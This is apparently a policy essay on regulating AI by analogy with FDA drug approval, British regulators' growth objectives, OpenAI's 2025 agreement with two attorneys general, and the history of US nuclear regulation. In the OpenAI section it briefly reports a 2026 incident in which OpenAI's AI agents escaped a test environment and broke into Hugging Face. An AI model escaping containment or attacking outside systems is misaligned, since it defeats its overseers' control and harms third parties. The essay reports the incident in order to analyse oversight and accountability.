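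Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, looked for the margin that would do patients the least harm overall. They measured the severity of a disease as

(D + Y) ÷ (D + N),

where D is the number of deaths it causes in a year, Y is the years that people live with disability because of it, adjusted for how bad the disability is, and N is the number of people who have it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The same calculation for the side effects of medical treatment gives 0.07. Rejecting a working drug for pancreatic cancer therefore does about ten times as much harm per patient as approving a useless one. For prostate cancer, rejecting a working drug does slightly less harm than approving a useless one.

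Take 1,000 useless drugs and 1,000 working drugs for pancreatic cancer, each tested on 1,027 patients and compared with 1,027 others. On the study's assumptions, the usual standard would approve 25 of the useless drugs and reject about 191 of the working ones. If each mistake counts in proportion to the harm it does per patient, the total is

25 × 0.07 + 191 × 0.71 ≈ 137.

If useless drugs could pass 27.9% of the time, the regulator would approve 279 of them but reject only about 12 working drugs. The total would fall to about 28. Montazerhodjat and Lo calculate that 27.9% is the best standard for this disease when they also count harm to patients during the trial and harm from delay. For prostate cancer they calculate 1.2%, which is stricter than the usual rule. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of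 23.9–27.8% for the first disease and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

In the 2015 version, the usual standard is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lenient for the other five, which include diabetes and breast cancer. The results therefore support adjusting the standard to each disease rather than lowering it for every disease.

The exact percentages depend heavily on the assumptions. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that half of all drugs entering these trials work. If 60% did, the best standard for pancreatic cancer would rise to 51.2%, so more than half of useless drugs would pass. If only 10% worked, their formula would give about 8% for a trial of the same size. A lenient standard might reduce the share that work, because companies would have more reason to test weak candidates. The study also uses the same figure for side effects in every disease, although some drugs are far more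 toxic than others.

### Gains as a reason to accept limits

Benefits may also help get safety rules adopted. Suppose a safety limit would cost a developer 5 units and prevent harm worth 20 worldwide, of which the developer would bear 1. A developer that considers only its own interests will refuse, because accepting would leave it worse off by 4. If the government offers it something worth 5 in return, such as access to public computing, it gains 1 overall and accepts. Everyone else avoids harm worth 19, so they gain even after paying for the offer.

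The government must reserve the public computers for developers that accept the limit, because a developer that could use them anyway would refuse the limit. It must also be able to withdraw access if a developer breaks the agreement. Even then, some developers would have accepted the limit without the offer, and others may hold out for more once they see that refusing gets them a better offer.

Drug companies have an especially strong incentive of this kind, because they cannot sell a drug until the FDA approves it. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) credits this requirement with giving them strong motives to comply and to produce evidence. AI companies lack similar motives, and wealthy ones often treat fines as a business expense. A government can withhold access to its market until companies comply, but no world authority can do the same to states. An international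 agreement has to offer states some other benefit, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does with civilian nuclear technology.

Lawmakers may respond to the same incentive. A bill that both funds research and imposes safety duties might win votes from legislators who mainly want economic growth and from those who mainly want safety.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Drug reviewers can weigh benefits because companies must first measure them in controlled trials on people with a particular disease. A general-purpose AI model has no single use to test. Most of its benefits depend on what customers do with it after release, so a regulator deciding before release would have to rely largely on forecasts. Most of those would come from the company that wants to sell the model. If the company forecasts a benefit of 20 when the true figure is 10, a model with an expected harm of 12 would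 pass a test that compares benefit with harm, but would leave the public worse off by 2.

Advocates of fast release tend to overestimate its benefits. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* lists reading medical scans, speeding up drug discovery and detecting fraud among the benefits that requiring prior approval would hold back. It argues that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a treatment, because it could slow progress across the whole economy. But people can already use existing models for many of these tasks. An FDA reviewer would compare a new drug with current treatments and count only the improvement. By the same method, the loss from delaying an AI model is the improvement it would offer over models already on sale.

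Measurements can mislead even in medicine. Science-Based Medicine's *The FDA's accelerated drug approval program is failing to protect cancer patients* explains that cancer trials often measure how long patients go without their disease getting worse, and that a drug can lengthen this time without lengthening their lives. A company's evidence that its model scores well on a biology test is even weaker evidence that the model will help anyone develop a medicine.

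The risks of AI also differ from those of drugs. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) warn that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly. Regulators would struggle to define the product and may be too uncertain about its harms to assign them probabilities. Patients also bear most of a drug's risk and get most of its benefit. The FDA considers other people when it reviews vaccines or opioids, but the main victims of an AI disaster could be people who never used the model and gained nothing from it.

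Regulators could still explain their decisions in writing, as the FDA does. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that US officials have held back frontier models and later allowed their release, although "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". A written assessment would let outsiders see which benefits officials had counted and how they had judged the risks.

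Regulators would find it much harder to copy the requirement for substantial evidence of benefit. If they enforced it for every use of a general-purpose model, developers would need years of trials before release, and the public would lose the early access that supporters of weighing benefits against risks want to protect. Without the requirement, a developer could use an untested benefit to justify a measured risk.

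## The case for one document that puts safety first

People who take the middle position agree that a developer might use untested benefits to justify real risks. They would still let a safety document promote benefits if it also states which aim takes priority when the two conflict. This would address Jensen's complaint that a manager with two unranked objectives can defend almost any choice.

### Three ways to rank benefits below safety

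Rule-makers can set a safety floor and let officials weigh benefits only for models that meet it. They can also give an agency a secondary objective, which it pursues only as far as its primary objective allows. A secondary objective has little effect, however, until someone decides how much safety is enough. Suppose a regulator must keep the expected harm from a model at 2 or below and can choose among three testing rules, which would leave harms of 1, 1.5 and 2, with benefits of 12, 15 and 16. All three meet the primary objective, so the regulator chooses the third, which has the largest benefit. If its primary objective were instead to minimize harm, it would have to choose the first, and benefits would matter only when two rules were equally safe.

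Different people can also decide each question. One official checks whether a model meets the safety floor, without seeing any forecast of its benefits. Models that pass go to a colleague who weighs their benefits against their remaining risks. The safety official has no promotional work that could draw effort away from safety, which was the danger in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. The two officials can still share test results because they work in the same agency.

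### One example under three rules

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to approve two AI models. Model B is far more capable than model A, and more dangerous. Benefits and harms are measured in the same units.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | 100 | 1,000 |
| Ordinary expected harm, such as fraud | 20 | 200 |
| Chance of a catastrophe costing 500,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
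| Expected harm from catastrophe | 5 | 500 |
| Total expected harm | 25 | 700 |
| Benefit minus total harm | 75 | 300 |

A safety-only rule that caps total expected harm at 10 blocks both models. The public then loses model A's net benefit of 75, mainly because of ordinary harms that its benefits easily outweigh. A weighing rule allows both models and gives B four times A's score. A floor that blocks any model with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, followed by weighing for the models that pass, allows only A.

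Suppose B's developer has overestimated its benefit, and the true figure is 500. B's net benefit is then minus 200, so it should have failed the weighing rule. The developer could make B pass that rule by claiming any benefit above 700, but B fails the floor whatever benefit the developer claims.

If the original figures are right, however, refusing B deprives the public of an expected gain of 300, and supporters of a floor need a reason to give that up. One reason is that a good average matters little if a single loss is irreparable. B produces a gain of 800 when no catastrophe happens, so one catastrophe would cancel the gains from 625 such models. The risks also accumulate. If developers released 100 models like B, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 10%, compared with about 1% for 100 models exactly at the floor.

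The floor also gives the developer a reason to make B safer, while the weighing rule would approve B as it is. If more work on safeguards cut the chance of catastrophe to 1 in 10,000, B would meet the floor and its net benefit would rise to 750.

The example's biggest omission is uncertainty about the chance of catastrophe. Nobody can work out how often a model like B causes a catastrophe by counting past AI catastrophes, so an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The weighing rule's approval of B is very sensitive to such errors, since B does more harm than good if the true chance is above 1 in 625. The floor would wrongly refuse B only if the estimate were at least ten times too high. For model A, the floor is slightly more sensitive to such errors than the weighing rule. The floor would wrongly approve A if the true chance were more than ten times the estimate, while the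 weighing rule would do so only if it were more than 16 times.

The example also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a catastrophe. The floor limits only the probability, so it would still rule out B if the catastrophe did a tenth as much harm. And the example leaves out what other developers do. If a competitor already sells a model as dangerous as B, ruling out B may prevent little harm.

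### A financial regulator with a secondary objective

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, is a working example of a regulator with a secondary objective. Its primary objectives include protecting consumers and keeping markets honest. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 added the secondary objective of supporting Britain's competitiveness and growth, and required the FCA to report on it annually for two years, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *FCA reports on progress under SCGO* (2025).

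The FCA's *Our secondary objective* sets out two limits on the growth objective. The FCA must advance it "so far as reasonably possible" while working towards its primary objectives. The objective also applies only to the FCA's general work, such as making rules, issuing guidance and setting policy, and not to decisions about whether to authorise a particular firm, how to supervise it or whether to punish it. An AI regulator with the same mandate could consider growth when it wrote its testing rules, but not when it decided whether a particular model had passed.

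The FCA also keeps a public record of how it applies the ranking. Its *Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective* log links each new rule first to the FCA's operational objectives and then to growth, so outsiders can look for rules that serve growth but have only a weak connection to consumers or markets.

The boundary around individual decisions is less firm in practice. The FCA's June 2026 update on its growth work included faster supervision and authorisation, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA and PRA report on progress in advancing secondary competitiveness* (2026). Faster processes can leave staff less time to examine each firm, though standards need not be laxer. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness and has the same secondary objective, emphasised that growth must remain consistent with their primary objectives.

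Critics have complained that the objective is unclear. GlobalCapital's *FCA and PRA's growth objective is not fit for purpose* (2025) called on the government to clarify or scrap it. A House of Lords committee titled its 2025 report on the subject "Growing pains: clarity and culture change required" (UK Parliament).

Ranking the objectives does not settle every question. If a regulator relaxes its tests of whether mortgage borrowers can afford their loans, more people can buy homes, but more will also lose them. Even if the regulator puts consumer protection first, someone must still decide how many repossessions to accept. The example comes from *Regulating for growth* (2026), the National Audit Office's audit of the government's plan to make regulators support growth. The auditors found that the two departments running the plan had not asked other departments to state how much risk their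 regulators should accept.

### The growth duty

Many other British regulators have a growth duty that is not clearly ranked against their other duties. Under the *Deregulation Act 2015*, they must "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth", which includes considering the importance of acting only when necessary and in proportion to the problem. The duty took effect in March 2017, and the government extended it to the communications, energy and water regulators in May 2024, according to the Department for Business and Trade.

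*Growth Duty* (2024), the department's guidance, states that the duty "does not legitimise non-compliance with other duties or objectives" and that regulators may not pursue growth at the expense of "necessary protections". But the department leaves regulators to decide how to balance their duties, and says only that other duties "may take precedence" over growth. If the law required a regulator to inspect every factory once a year, it could not skip one to promote growth, but if the law required "adequate" inspection, it could consider growth when deciding what was adequate.

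Parliament created the growth duty partly because regulators were already ranking their aims. A review of an earlier code of practice had found that they tended to treat growth as subsidiary, according to the *Deregulation Act 2015 Explanatory Notes*. The duty was meant to raise the rank of growth, which is a benefit, whereas supporters of the middle position want to keep the rank of benefits low.

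The duty seems to have changed what regulators do. Of the 56 that answered the National Audit Office's survey, 71% reported taking specific steps because of it. The energy regulator, Ofgem, said the duty had contributed to a decision to bring forward £28 billion of investment in electricity transmission. But the government had no definitive list of the regulators covered, and only 18 responded when it asked for voluntary reports in 2024. The auditors could not tell whether the duty had increased growth. They did not audit the regulators' actions, so the survey cannot show whether protection suffered.

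### OpenAI's agreement with two attorneys general

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, accepted a different kind of ranking in October 2025. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, benefits all of humanity. It wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed not to object if OpenAI accepted certain terms.

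Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the company's directors must consider only the mission when they deal with safety and security, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and the nonprofit had a year to find a second director who was not on the company's board.

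Delaware's attorney general described the result as "primacy for safety and security" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). But the terms rank the mission above profit, not safety above benefits, and OpenAI's mission includes spreading AI's benefits as well as developing it safely. A director who considered only humanity's interests, and not the money OpenAI would make, could therefore approve model B in the example, because its expected benefit to the public exceeds its expected harm by 300. The FDA similarly weighs the benefits to patients but not the manufacturer's profits.

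When OpenAI restructured, a critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Some evidence has since appeared. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more data. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, counts this as compliance with the 2025 agreement's term on halting releases. But the dates of the delays are not public, so some may have come before the agreement.

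The coalition rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the requirement to consider only the mission. It cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in is strong evidence of poor safeguards but weaker evidence about the directors' motives, since they could neglect a danger without thinking of shareholders. The coalition also found no public sign that the committee, whose members are part-time, has its own staff to oversee the company.

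California went further and sued in November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". If the state proves this, the mission-only requirement will not have changed how OpenAI worked in the year after the company agreed to it.

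OpenAI has also only partly separated its decision-makers. It met the deadline for a second independent director by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026. But nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, another assessment by critics. Those nine must ignore shareholders' interests when they discuss safety, then consider them again for other business.

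### Political pressure

Officials can weaken a safety-first ranking without changing its wording. If they moved the floor in the example from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500, model B would pass, and they could still claim to put safety first. They could get the same result by keeping the floor and accepting a lower estimate of B's risk.

British regulators have come under this kind of pressure. The Prime Minister wrote to 17 of them in December 2024 about their contribution to growth, according to HM Treasury, the finance ministry. The FCA then had to report on its response to the letter as well as on its legal objective. In March 2025 the government published a plan to make regulators less averse to risk, and by October it included pledges from the nuclear safety regulator. The government has also promised to strengthen the growth duty. Civil Service World's *Government 'needs clearer plan' to deliver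 growth through regulatory reform* (2026) reported that a parliamentary committee criticised ministries in June 2026 for lacking a "robust plan" to cut the cost of regulation. The FCA's consumer protection objective still formally ranks above growth, but most of this pressure favours growth.

A prime minister could send the same letter to a regulator whose only task was safety, but that regulator could reply that it had no legal power to pursue growth, whereas the FCA has a duty to do so. Legislators could make a ranking harder to erode by writing the safety floor into law as a number, so that loosening it required a public vote. They would still depend on officials to estimate honestly whether a model met the floor.

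### Floors without reliable estimates

An honest official may have no sound way to make that estimate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that no level of catastrophic AI risk is acceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Taken literally, this sets the floor at zero risk and would rule out any model with even a remote chance of causing a catastrophe. To allow any such model, a regulator needs a higher number and a way to check models against it.

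One alternative is to set a threshold for what a model can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) classified the model Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's policy requires stronger safeguards for a model at this level. Testers can check for these abilities without estimating the probability of a disaster.

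But someone still has to judge whether the safeguards are strong enough, which again requires estimating the remaining risk. Not For Private Gain criticises OpenAI for failing to specify the safeguards for this level before Astra reached it. A developer that chooses safeguards after building a model may be tempted to choose ones it can put in place quickly.

Regulators could also count uncertainty about a model's risk against its developer. Suppose experts' estimates of the chance that model A causes a catastrophe range from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 5,000. Under a cautious rule, regulators would use the highest estimate and refuse to approve A until better evidence brought that estimate down to the floor of 1 in 10,000. The developer would then have a reason to pay for research into the risk. If nobody could produce better evidence, though, the rule would block useful models indefinitely.

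Poor estimates are no reason to prefer weighing to a floor, because weighing depends on more estimates. To weigh model B's benefits against its risks, a regulator needs the same probability it would use to apply the floor, as well as estimates of how much harm a catastrophe would do and how large the benefits would be.

### Where the three positions disagree

The disagreement between the three positions depends largely on four questions of fact.

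1. Does promoting a technology weaken safety work? Supporters of separate rules expect it to, while people who want safety ranked first expect harm mainly where the ranking is missing or vague.
2. Does separation cure the problem? If an agency stays just as lenient after losing its promotional duty, the cause was probably industry influence, politics or a lack of resources, and writing separate documents would not remove it.
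3. Do benefits win agreement? Offering them gains nothing for safety if companies and states would have accepted the same limits anyway.
4. Do developers use benefit clauses as cover? If they do, a ranking will help only if someone outside the company can enforce it.

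## Nuclear power under joint, separate and rejoined mandates

The history of American nuclear power bears on whether promoting a technology weakens safety work and whether separating the two jobs fixes the problem. Congress gave one agency both promotion and safety regulation in 1954, then split them in 1974. Since 2024, Congress and the White House have given the safety regulator part of the promotional job. Reactors, electricity demand and public opinion also changed over these years, so differences between the periods could have other causes.

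### Two duties for the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and gave the federal government a near monopoly of nuclear technology, mainly for weapons. By 1954 officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would beat the United States to practical nuclear power. Congress therefore passed a new Act that let private companies build reactors and directed the AEC to "encourage widespread participation" in peaceful uses of atomic energy and to write rules protecting the public from radiation. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, judge that these duties were incompatible within a single agency. They wrote as historians for the AEC's successor, which may make them more inclined to criticize the AEC.

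The 1954 Act did contain a kind of ranking. For research and development reactors, Congress told the AEC to impose the "minimum amount" of regulation that would allow it to protect public health and safety and promote national defense (the phrase appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961)). This resembles a secondary objective, but the AEC decided how much safety was enough, and its officials were very worried about requiring too much. Commissioner Willard Libby warned in 1955 that nuclear power might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

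### The Fermi 1 permit

A company needed two approvals to run a reactor. The AEC granted a construction permit if it had "reasonable assurance" that the company could build and operate the plant without undue risk to the public. It granted an operating licence once the finished plant met all the AEC's safety requirements. Construction could therefore begin while safety questions were still open.

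In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a fast breeder reactor, later known as Fermi 1, on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Toledo and 35 from Detroit. A breeder turns a form of uranium that cannot sustain a chain reaction into plutonium, which can. This one would produce about 1.2 times as much fuel as it consumed. It was far more complex than the water-cooled designs in earlier applications.

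The AEC consulted its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts. The committee reported that it had too little information to be confident the reactor could run at this site without endangering the public. It doubted the company could answer the open questions on its own timetable and urged the AEC to expand its experiments with breeders.

The committee's doubts became public almost by accident. At a budget hearing in June 1956, Representative Clarence Cannon badgered the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, about the slow progress of private nuclear power and suggested that the Detroit group never meant to build anything. Strauss replied that the company had already spent $8 million and that he would attend the ground-breaking on August 8, although the AEC was still deciding whether to grant the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, disclosed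 the committee's conclusions while trying to show why the AEC needed research money. The AEC refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy of the committee's report. It offered one to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC in Congress, only if the Joint Committee kept it confidential.

The AEC's regulatory staff was more optimistic, because the company had agreed to carry out tests. On August 2 the commissioners voted three to one for the permit and inserted the word "conditional". Harold Vance, who voted with the majority, admitted that the commissioners would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but he said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

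Vance's remark is unusually good evidence of dilution, because a commissioner gave a promotional reason for departing from the usual safety test. The episode also fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory that people neglect work their superiors cannot easily see. Strauss could answer a hostile congressman by pointing to a ground-breaking ceremony, but he had nothing similar to point to when a safety question was unanswered. Walker and Wellock observe that officials more readily assumed that someone would solve the safety problems than that companies would build reactors.

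Some of the pressure came from Congress, and a separate regulator would have faced it too. The Joint Committee wanted faster progress, and in 1956 two of its Democratic members proposed that the AEC build six pilot plants itself. Their bill narrowly failed. The committee was also furious about the Fermi 1 permit, and its chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, asked his staff whether to split the AEC. They advised against it for the time being, mainly because an agency that only regulated would struggle to recruit qualified people.

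Anderson settled for three reforms: writing the advisory committee into law, publishing its reports on licence applications, and requiring a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC opposed all three, so he attached them to a bill that it badly wanted. That bill became the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which added $500 million of government accident insurance for each reactor to the $60 million available from private insurers. General Electric had told Congress that it would stop work on a plant in Illinois without such a law. The AEC accepted the reforms rather than risk losing the insurance. Putting the safety reforms in a law that promoted nuclear power helped them pass, as supporters of joint documents would predict, although Anderson might have won them later by other means.

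Three labor unions challenged the permit. After long hearings, the AEC confirmed it in 1959, while acknowledging that nobody had "positively established" that such a reactor could run without a credible chance of releasing significant radioactivity. A federal appeals court set the permit aside in 1960 because it thought the AEC needed to make a full safety finding before construction. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in June 1961. The majority reasoned that reactor technology was changing fast and that engineers might solve some problems while building the plant, so the AEC could postpone its definitive finding until the company applied to operate it. The government and the company conceded that the AEC would have no authority at that stage to consider how much the company had spent.

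Justice William Douglas, with Justice Hugo Black, dissented. Douglas argued that once a company has spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and that no agency wants to be responsible for an expensive plant that sits unused. This objection applies equally to an agency with no promotional duty. Splitting the AEC would have removed Vance's reason for hurrying, but a safety-only regulator with the same two-step licence would still have had to decide whether a finished reactor should stand idle.

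The ruling settled what the law allowed but did not establish that the reactor was safe. In October 1966, after the reactor had begun operating, a blockage in the coolant flow melted a small part of its fuel, though nobody was injured.

### The emergency cooling dispute

Utilities bought four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Many of the new designs were for 800 megawatts or more, although operators had experience only with reactors of up to about 200 megawatts. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its caseload grew by about 600%, so each employee had between four and five times as much work. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months.

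Larger reactors brought a new danger. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and larger ones produce more, but manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings in proportion. The advisory committee pressed the AEC to study the problem. In 1967 an AEC task force reported that if a reactor lost its cooling water and the emergency cooling system also failed, the melting core might breach the containment. The public's protection now depended heavily on emergency cooling, which engineers had barely tested.

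The AEC had planned a test reactor in Idaho, but weak management, a change of design and reduced funding delayed it. The agency also moved money from this project and other safety research on existing reactors to breeder reactor development, despite complaints from the advisory committee and its own regulatory staff. Dilution is easiest to measure in cases like this, where an agency moves resources from safety work to a promotional goal.

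In preliminary experiments in late 1970 and early 1971, researchers electrically heated a model core nine inches long, let the cooling water escape through a break, and injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it ran out through the same break without reaching the core. The tests did not prove that a real system would fail, because a real core was 12 feet long and the model differed in other ways. But the researchers had not expected the result, which cast doubt on the methods the AEC used to predict accidents.

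AEC officials tried to keep the tests from the public and even from the Joint Committee. Utilities were demanding faster licences, and the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor. In June 1971 the AEC published interim rules for emergency cooling before its own task force had finished studying the problem. The rules forced some plants to run at lower temperatures, which reduced their power output. But the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear power, called the rules vague and meaningless, and scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of its reservations.

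Public hearings began in January 1972 and took up 135 days over a year and a half. The transcript ran to more than 22,000 pages, and the AEC's experts contradicted one another on the record. The hearings damaged the agency's reputation but had far less effect on its rule. The final version, announced in December 1973, made small but important changes to the interim one.

The AEC could also be strict. In the same month as the interim cooling rules, it proposed to cut the radioactive releases it allowed from power plants by a factor of about 100, over the industry's protests. Its attitude to the industry then changed, though its legal duties did not. In July 1971 a federal court rebuked it for neglecting environmental reviews. That October its new chairman, James Schlesinger, told an industry audience not to expect the AEC to "fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles".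 The dual mandate evidently let different leaders act very differently.

### A regulator with one job

Critics compared the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. It was split partly because of this fear of lax regulation and partly to license reactors faster. Nixon asked Congress for a separate agency to speed up licensing after the Arab oil embargo of 1973. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 divided the AEC into the Energy Research and Development Administration, which took over developing nuclear technology, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing and safety.

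The NRC opened in January 1975 and continued the work that the AEC's regulatory staff had done for two decades. The main change was that its commissioners had no development program to protect, whereas AEC commissioners could overrule their safety staff to promote development, as they could have done over Fermi 1.

Four years later, on March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water drain from a reactor. The instrument readings confused the operators, who sharply reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. About half the core melted. The containment held, and fewer than 20 curies of radioactive iodine-131 escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor. Studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident.

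President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, concluded in 1979 that some of the AEC's promotional attitude persisted at the NRC, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience before safety. *Three Mile Island* (1980), in which Congress's auditors at the GAO reviewed eight investigations of the accident, reported that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had considered most of them unimportant. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the information together.

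Sympathy for the industry could explain these failures, but a regulator with no interest in promoting nuclear power could have made the same mistakes. Both the AEC and the NRC had assumed that a serious loss of coolant would most likely come from a break in a large pipe, so a faulty valve seemed minor. The Kemeny finding is therefore strong evidence that a new mandate does not quickly change an agency's habits, but weaker evidence that those habits caused the accident.

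The accident changed the NRC more visibly than the split had. Under its existing mandate, the agency stationed at least two inspectors at every plant site, tightened the training and testing of operators, created an office to study problems at working plants, and stopped issuing operating licences for almost a year.

Complaints of laxity continued. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a watchdog report, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements still missing across at least 62 plants. The NRC had classed some of these problems as resolved as early as 1978. Without a similar count for the AEC years, the figure can't be used to judge whether separation made things better or worse, but it does show that a safety-only agency can leave many important improvements unmade.

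### Did the NRC stifle nuclear power?

Other critics thought the NRC was much too strict. They could point to two New England plants, one from the early years of the AEC and one that opened under the NRC.

| | Yankee Rowe | Seabrook |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 175 megawatts | 1,150 megawatts |
| Construction cost | About $39 million | Over $6 billion |
| Cost per kilowatt | About $220 | Over $5,200 |
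| Applied for a construction permit | 1956 | 1973 |
| Received an operating licence | 1960 | 1990 |

Seabrook cost about 23 times as much per kilowatt. Consumer prices rose a little over fourfold between 1960 and 1990, so the real increase was roughly fivefold. The wait for an operating licence grew from four years to 17.

The NRC was responsible for only part of that wait. Seabrook's owners had first applied to the AEC. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, the governor of Massachusetts refused to help plan an evacuation of the area around the plant, which is in nearby New Hampshire. In 1988 the NRC got around the refusal by adopting a rule that assumed state officials would help in a real emergency, and it then licensed the plant. At Shoreham, on Long Island, the NRC licensed low-power operation, but the owner agreed with New York State never to run the plant. In both disputes the NRC was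 more willing than a state government to let a reactor open. The NRC also issued full-power licences to more than 40 other reactors in the nine years after August 1980.

The timing weakens the view that the NRC killed the industry. The NRC received no applications for construction permits after 1978, the year before Three Mile Island, so the rules that followed the accident cannot explain why utilities stopped applying, though they may help explain why utilities cancelled plants and placed no new orders. Complaints about slow licensing also predate the NRC. During the 1960s boom, one utility executive called the AEC's process "a modern day Spanish Inquisition", even though the AEC had a legal duty to promote the industry.

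Utilities had several other reasons to stop. General Electric and Westinghouse had sold early buyers complete plants at fixed prices that were misleadingly low. The companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars on these plants and eventually withdrew the offers. Manufacturers had also scaled up their designs much faster than they gained experience. Utilities had similar trouble with giant coal plants, which needed no licence from the AEC, so part of the problem was engineering.

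The sharp slowdown in the growth of electricity demand after the 1973 oil shock also mattered. In the 1960s demand was doubling about every ten years, so a utility supplying 100 units would plan to supply 200 a decade later. If growth slowed to 3% a year, customers would want only 134 units, and about two-thirds of the planned expansion would be unnecessary.

Interest rates rose in the same period, which made every delay more expensive. Suppose a plant needs $1 billion of labor and materials, and its owner borrows the whole sum halfway through construction. At 6% interest and six years of construction, the plant costs $1.19 billion by the time it opens. Doubling the construction time raises the cost to $1.42 billion, and doubling only the interest rate raises it to $1.40 billion. Doubling both raises it to $1.97 billion, an increase of $0.78 billion, although the separate increases add up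 to only $0.44 billion. If regulators caused the delay and financial markets caused the high rates, there is no single correct way to divide the extra cost between them.

Still, regulation imposed costs that the NRC itself came to question. In 1994 a consulting firm, Towers Perrin, reported to the industry's trade association that the NRC was "pricing nuclear power out of the competitive energy marketplace". The industry had an interest in that conclusion, but the NRC's chairman, Ivan Selin, acknowledged that the agency had contributed to rising costs and should look for rules that cost more than their health and safety benefits justified. In 1997 the commissioners required a new Westinghouse design to include a spray system in its containment building, even though risk calculations indicated that the plant was safe enough without one.

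The NRC's caution was defensible. Its own review in the 1980s had found that estimates of the chance of a core melting could be ten times too high or too low. Public opinion also limited how far it could relax its controls. In 1990 it proposed that materials exposing any individual to no more than 1 millirem of radiation a year, a hundredth of the new limit it was setting for members of the public, could qualify for exemption. People at public meetings called for the commissioners to resign or face criminal charges, and the NRC shelved the plan. A regulator that also had a duty to promote nuclear power would have faced the same opposition and might have been trusted even less.

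The NRC probably made reactors more expensive than safety required and helped discourage a revival, but the collapse in orders had causes that a different mandate would not have removed.

### Promotion returns

By the 2020s, reformers in both parties wanted more nuclear power to limit climate change and meet rising demand for electricity. They argued that the NRC considered the dangers of a new reactor but ignored the harm of not building it. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to say that it would regulate efficiently, without unnecessarily limiting nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The new mission statement includes enabling the use of nuclear technology as well as protecting the public.

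The NRC's duty not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily is narrower than the AEC's dual mandate. The NRC does not develop or subsidise reactors, and it must still find that a plant will provide "adequate protection" before licensing it, as the AEC had to under the 1954 Act. The duty is closer to the old instruction to use the minimum amount of regulation. It keeps the adequate protection requirement in place but gives officials a reason to question any rule that goes beyond it.

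President Trump went further with Executive Order 14300, which he signed on May 23, 2025. The order gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide an application to build and operate a new reactor, about as long as the AEC was taking in 1970 to review a construction permit alone. It also required the NRC to consider nuclear power's economic and national security benefits alongside safety. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as directing the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power.

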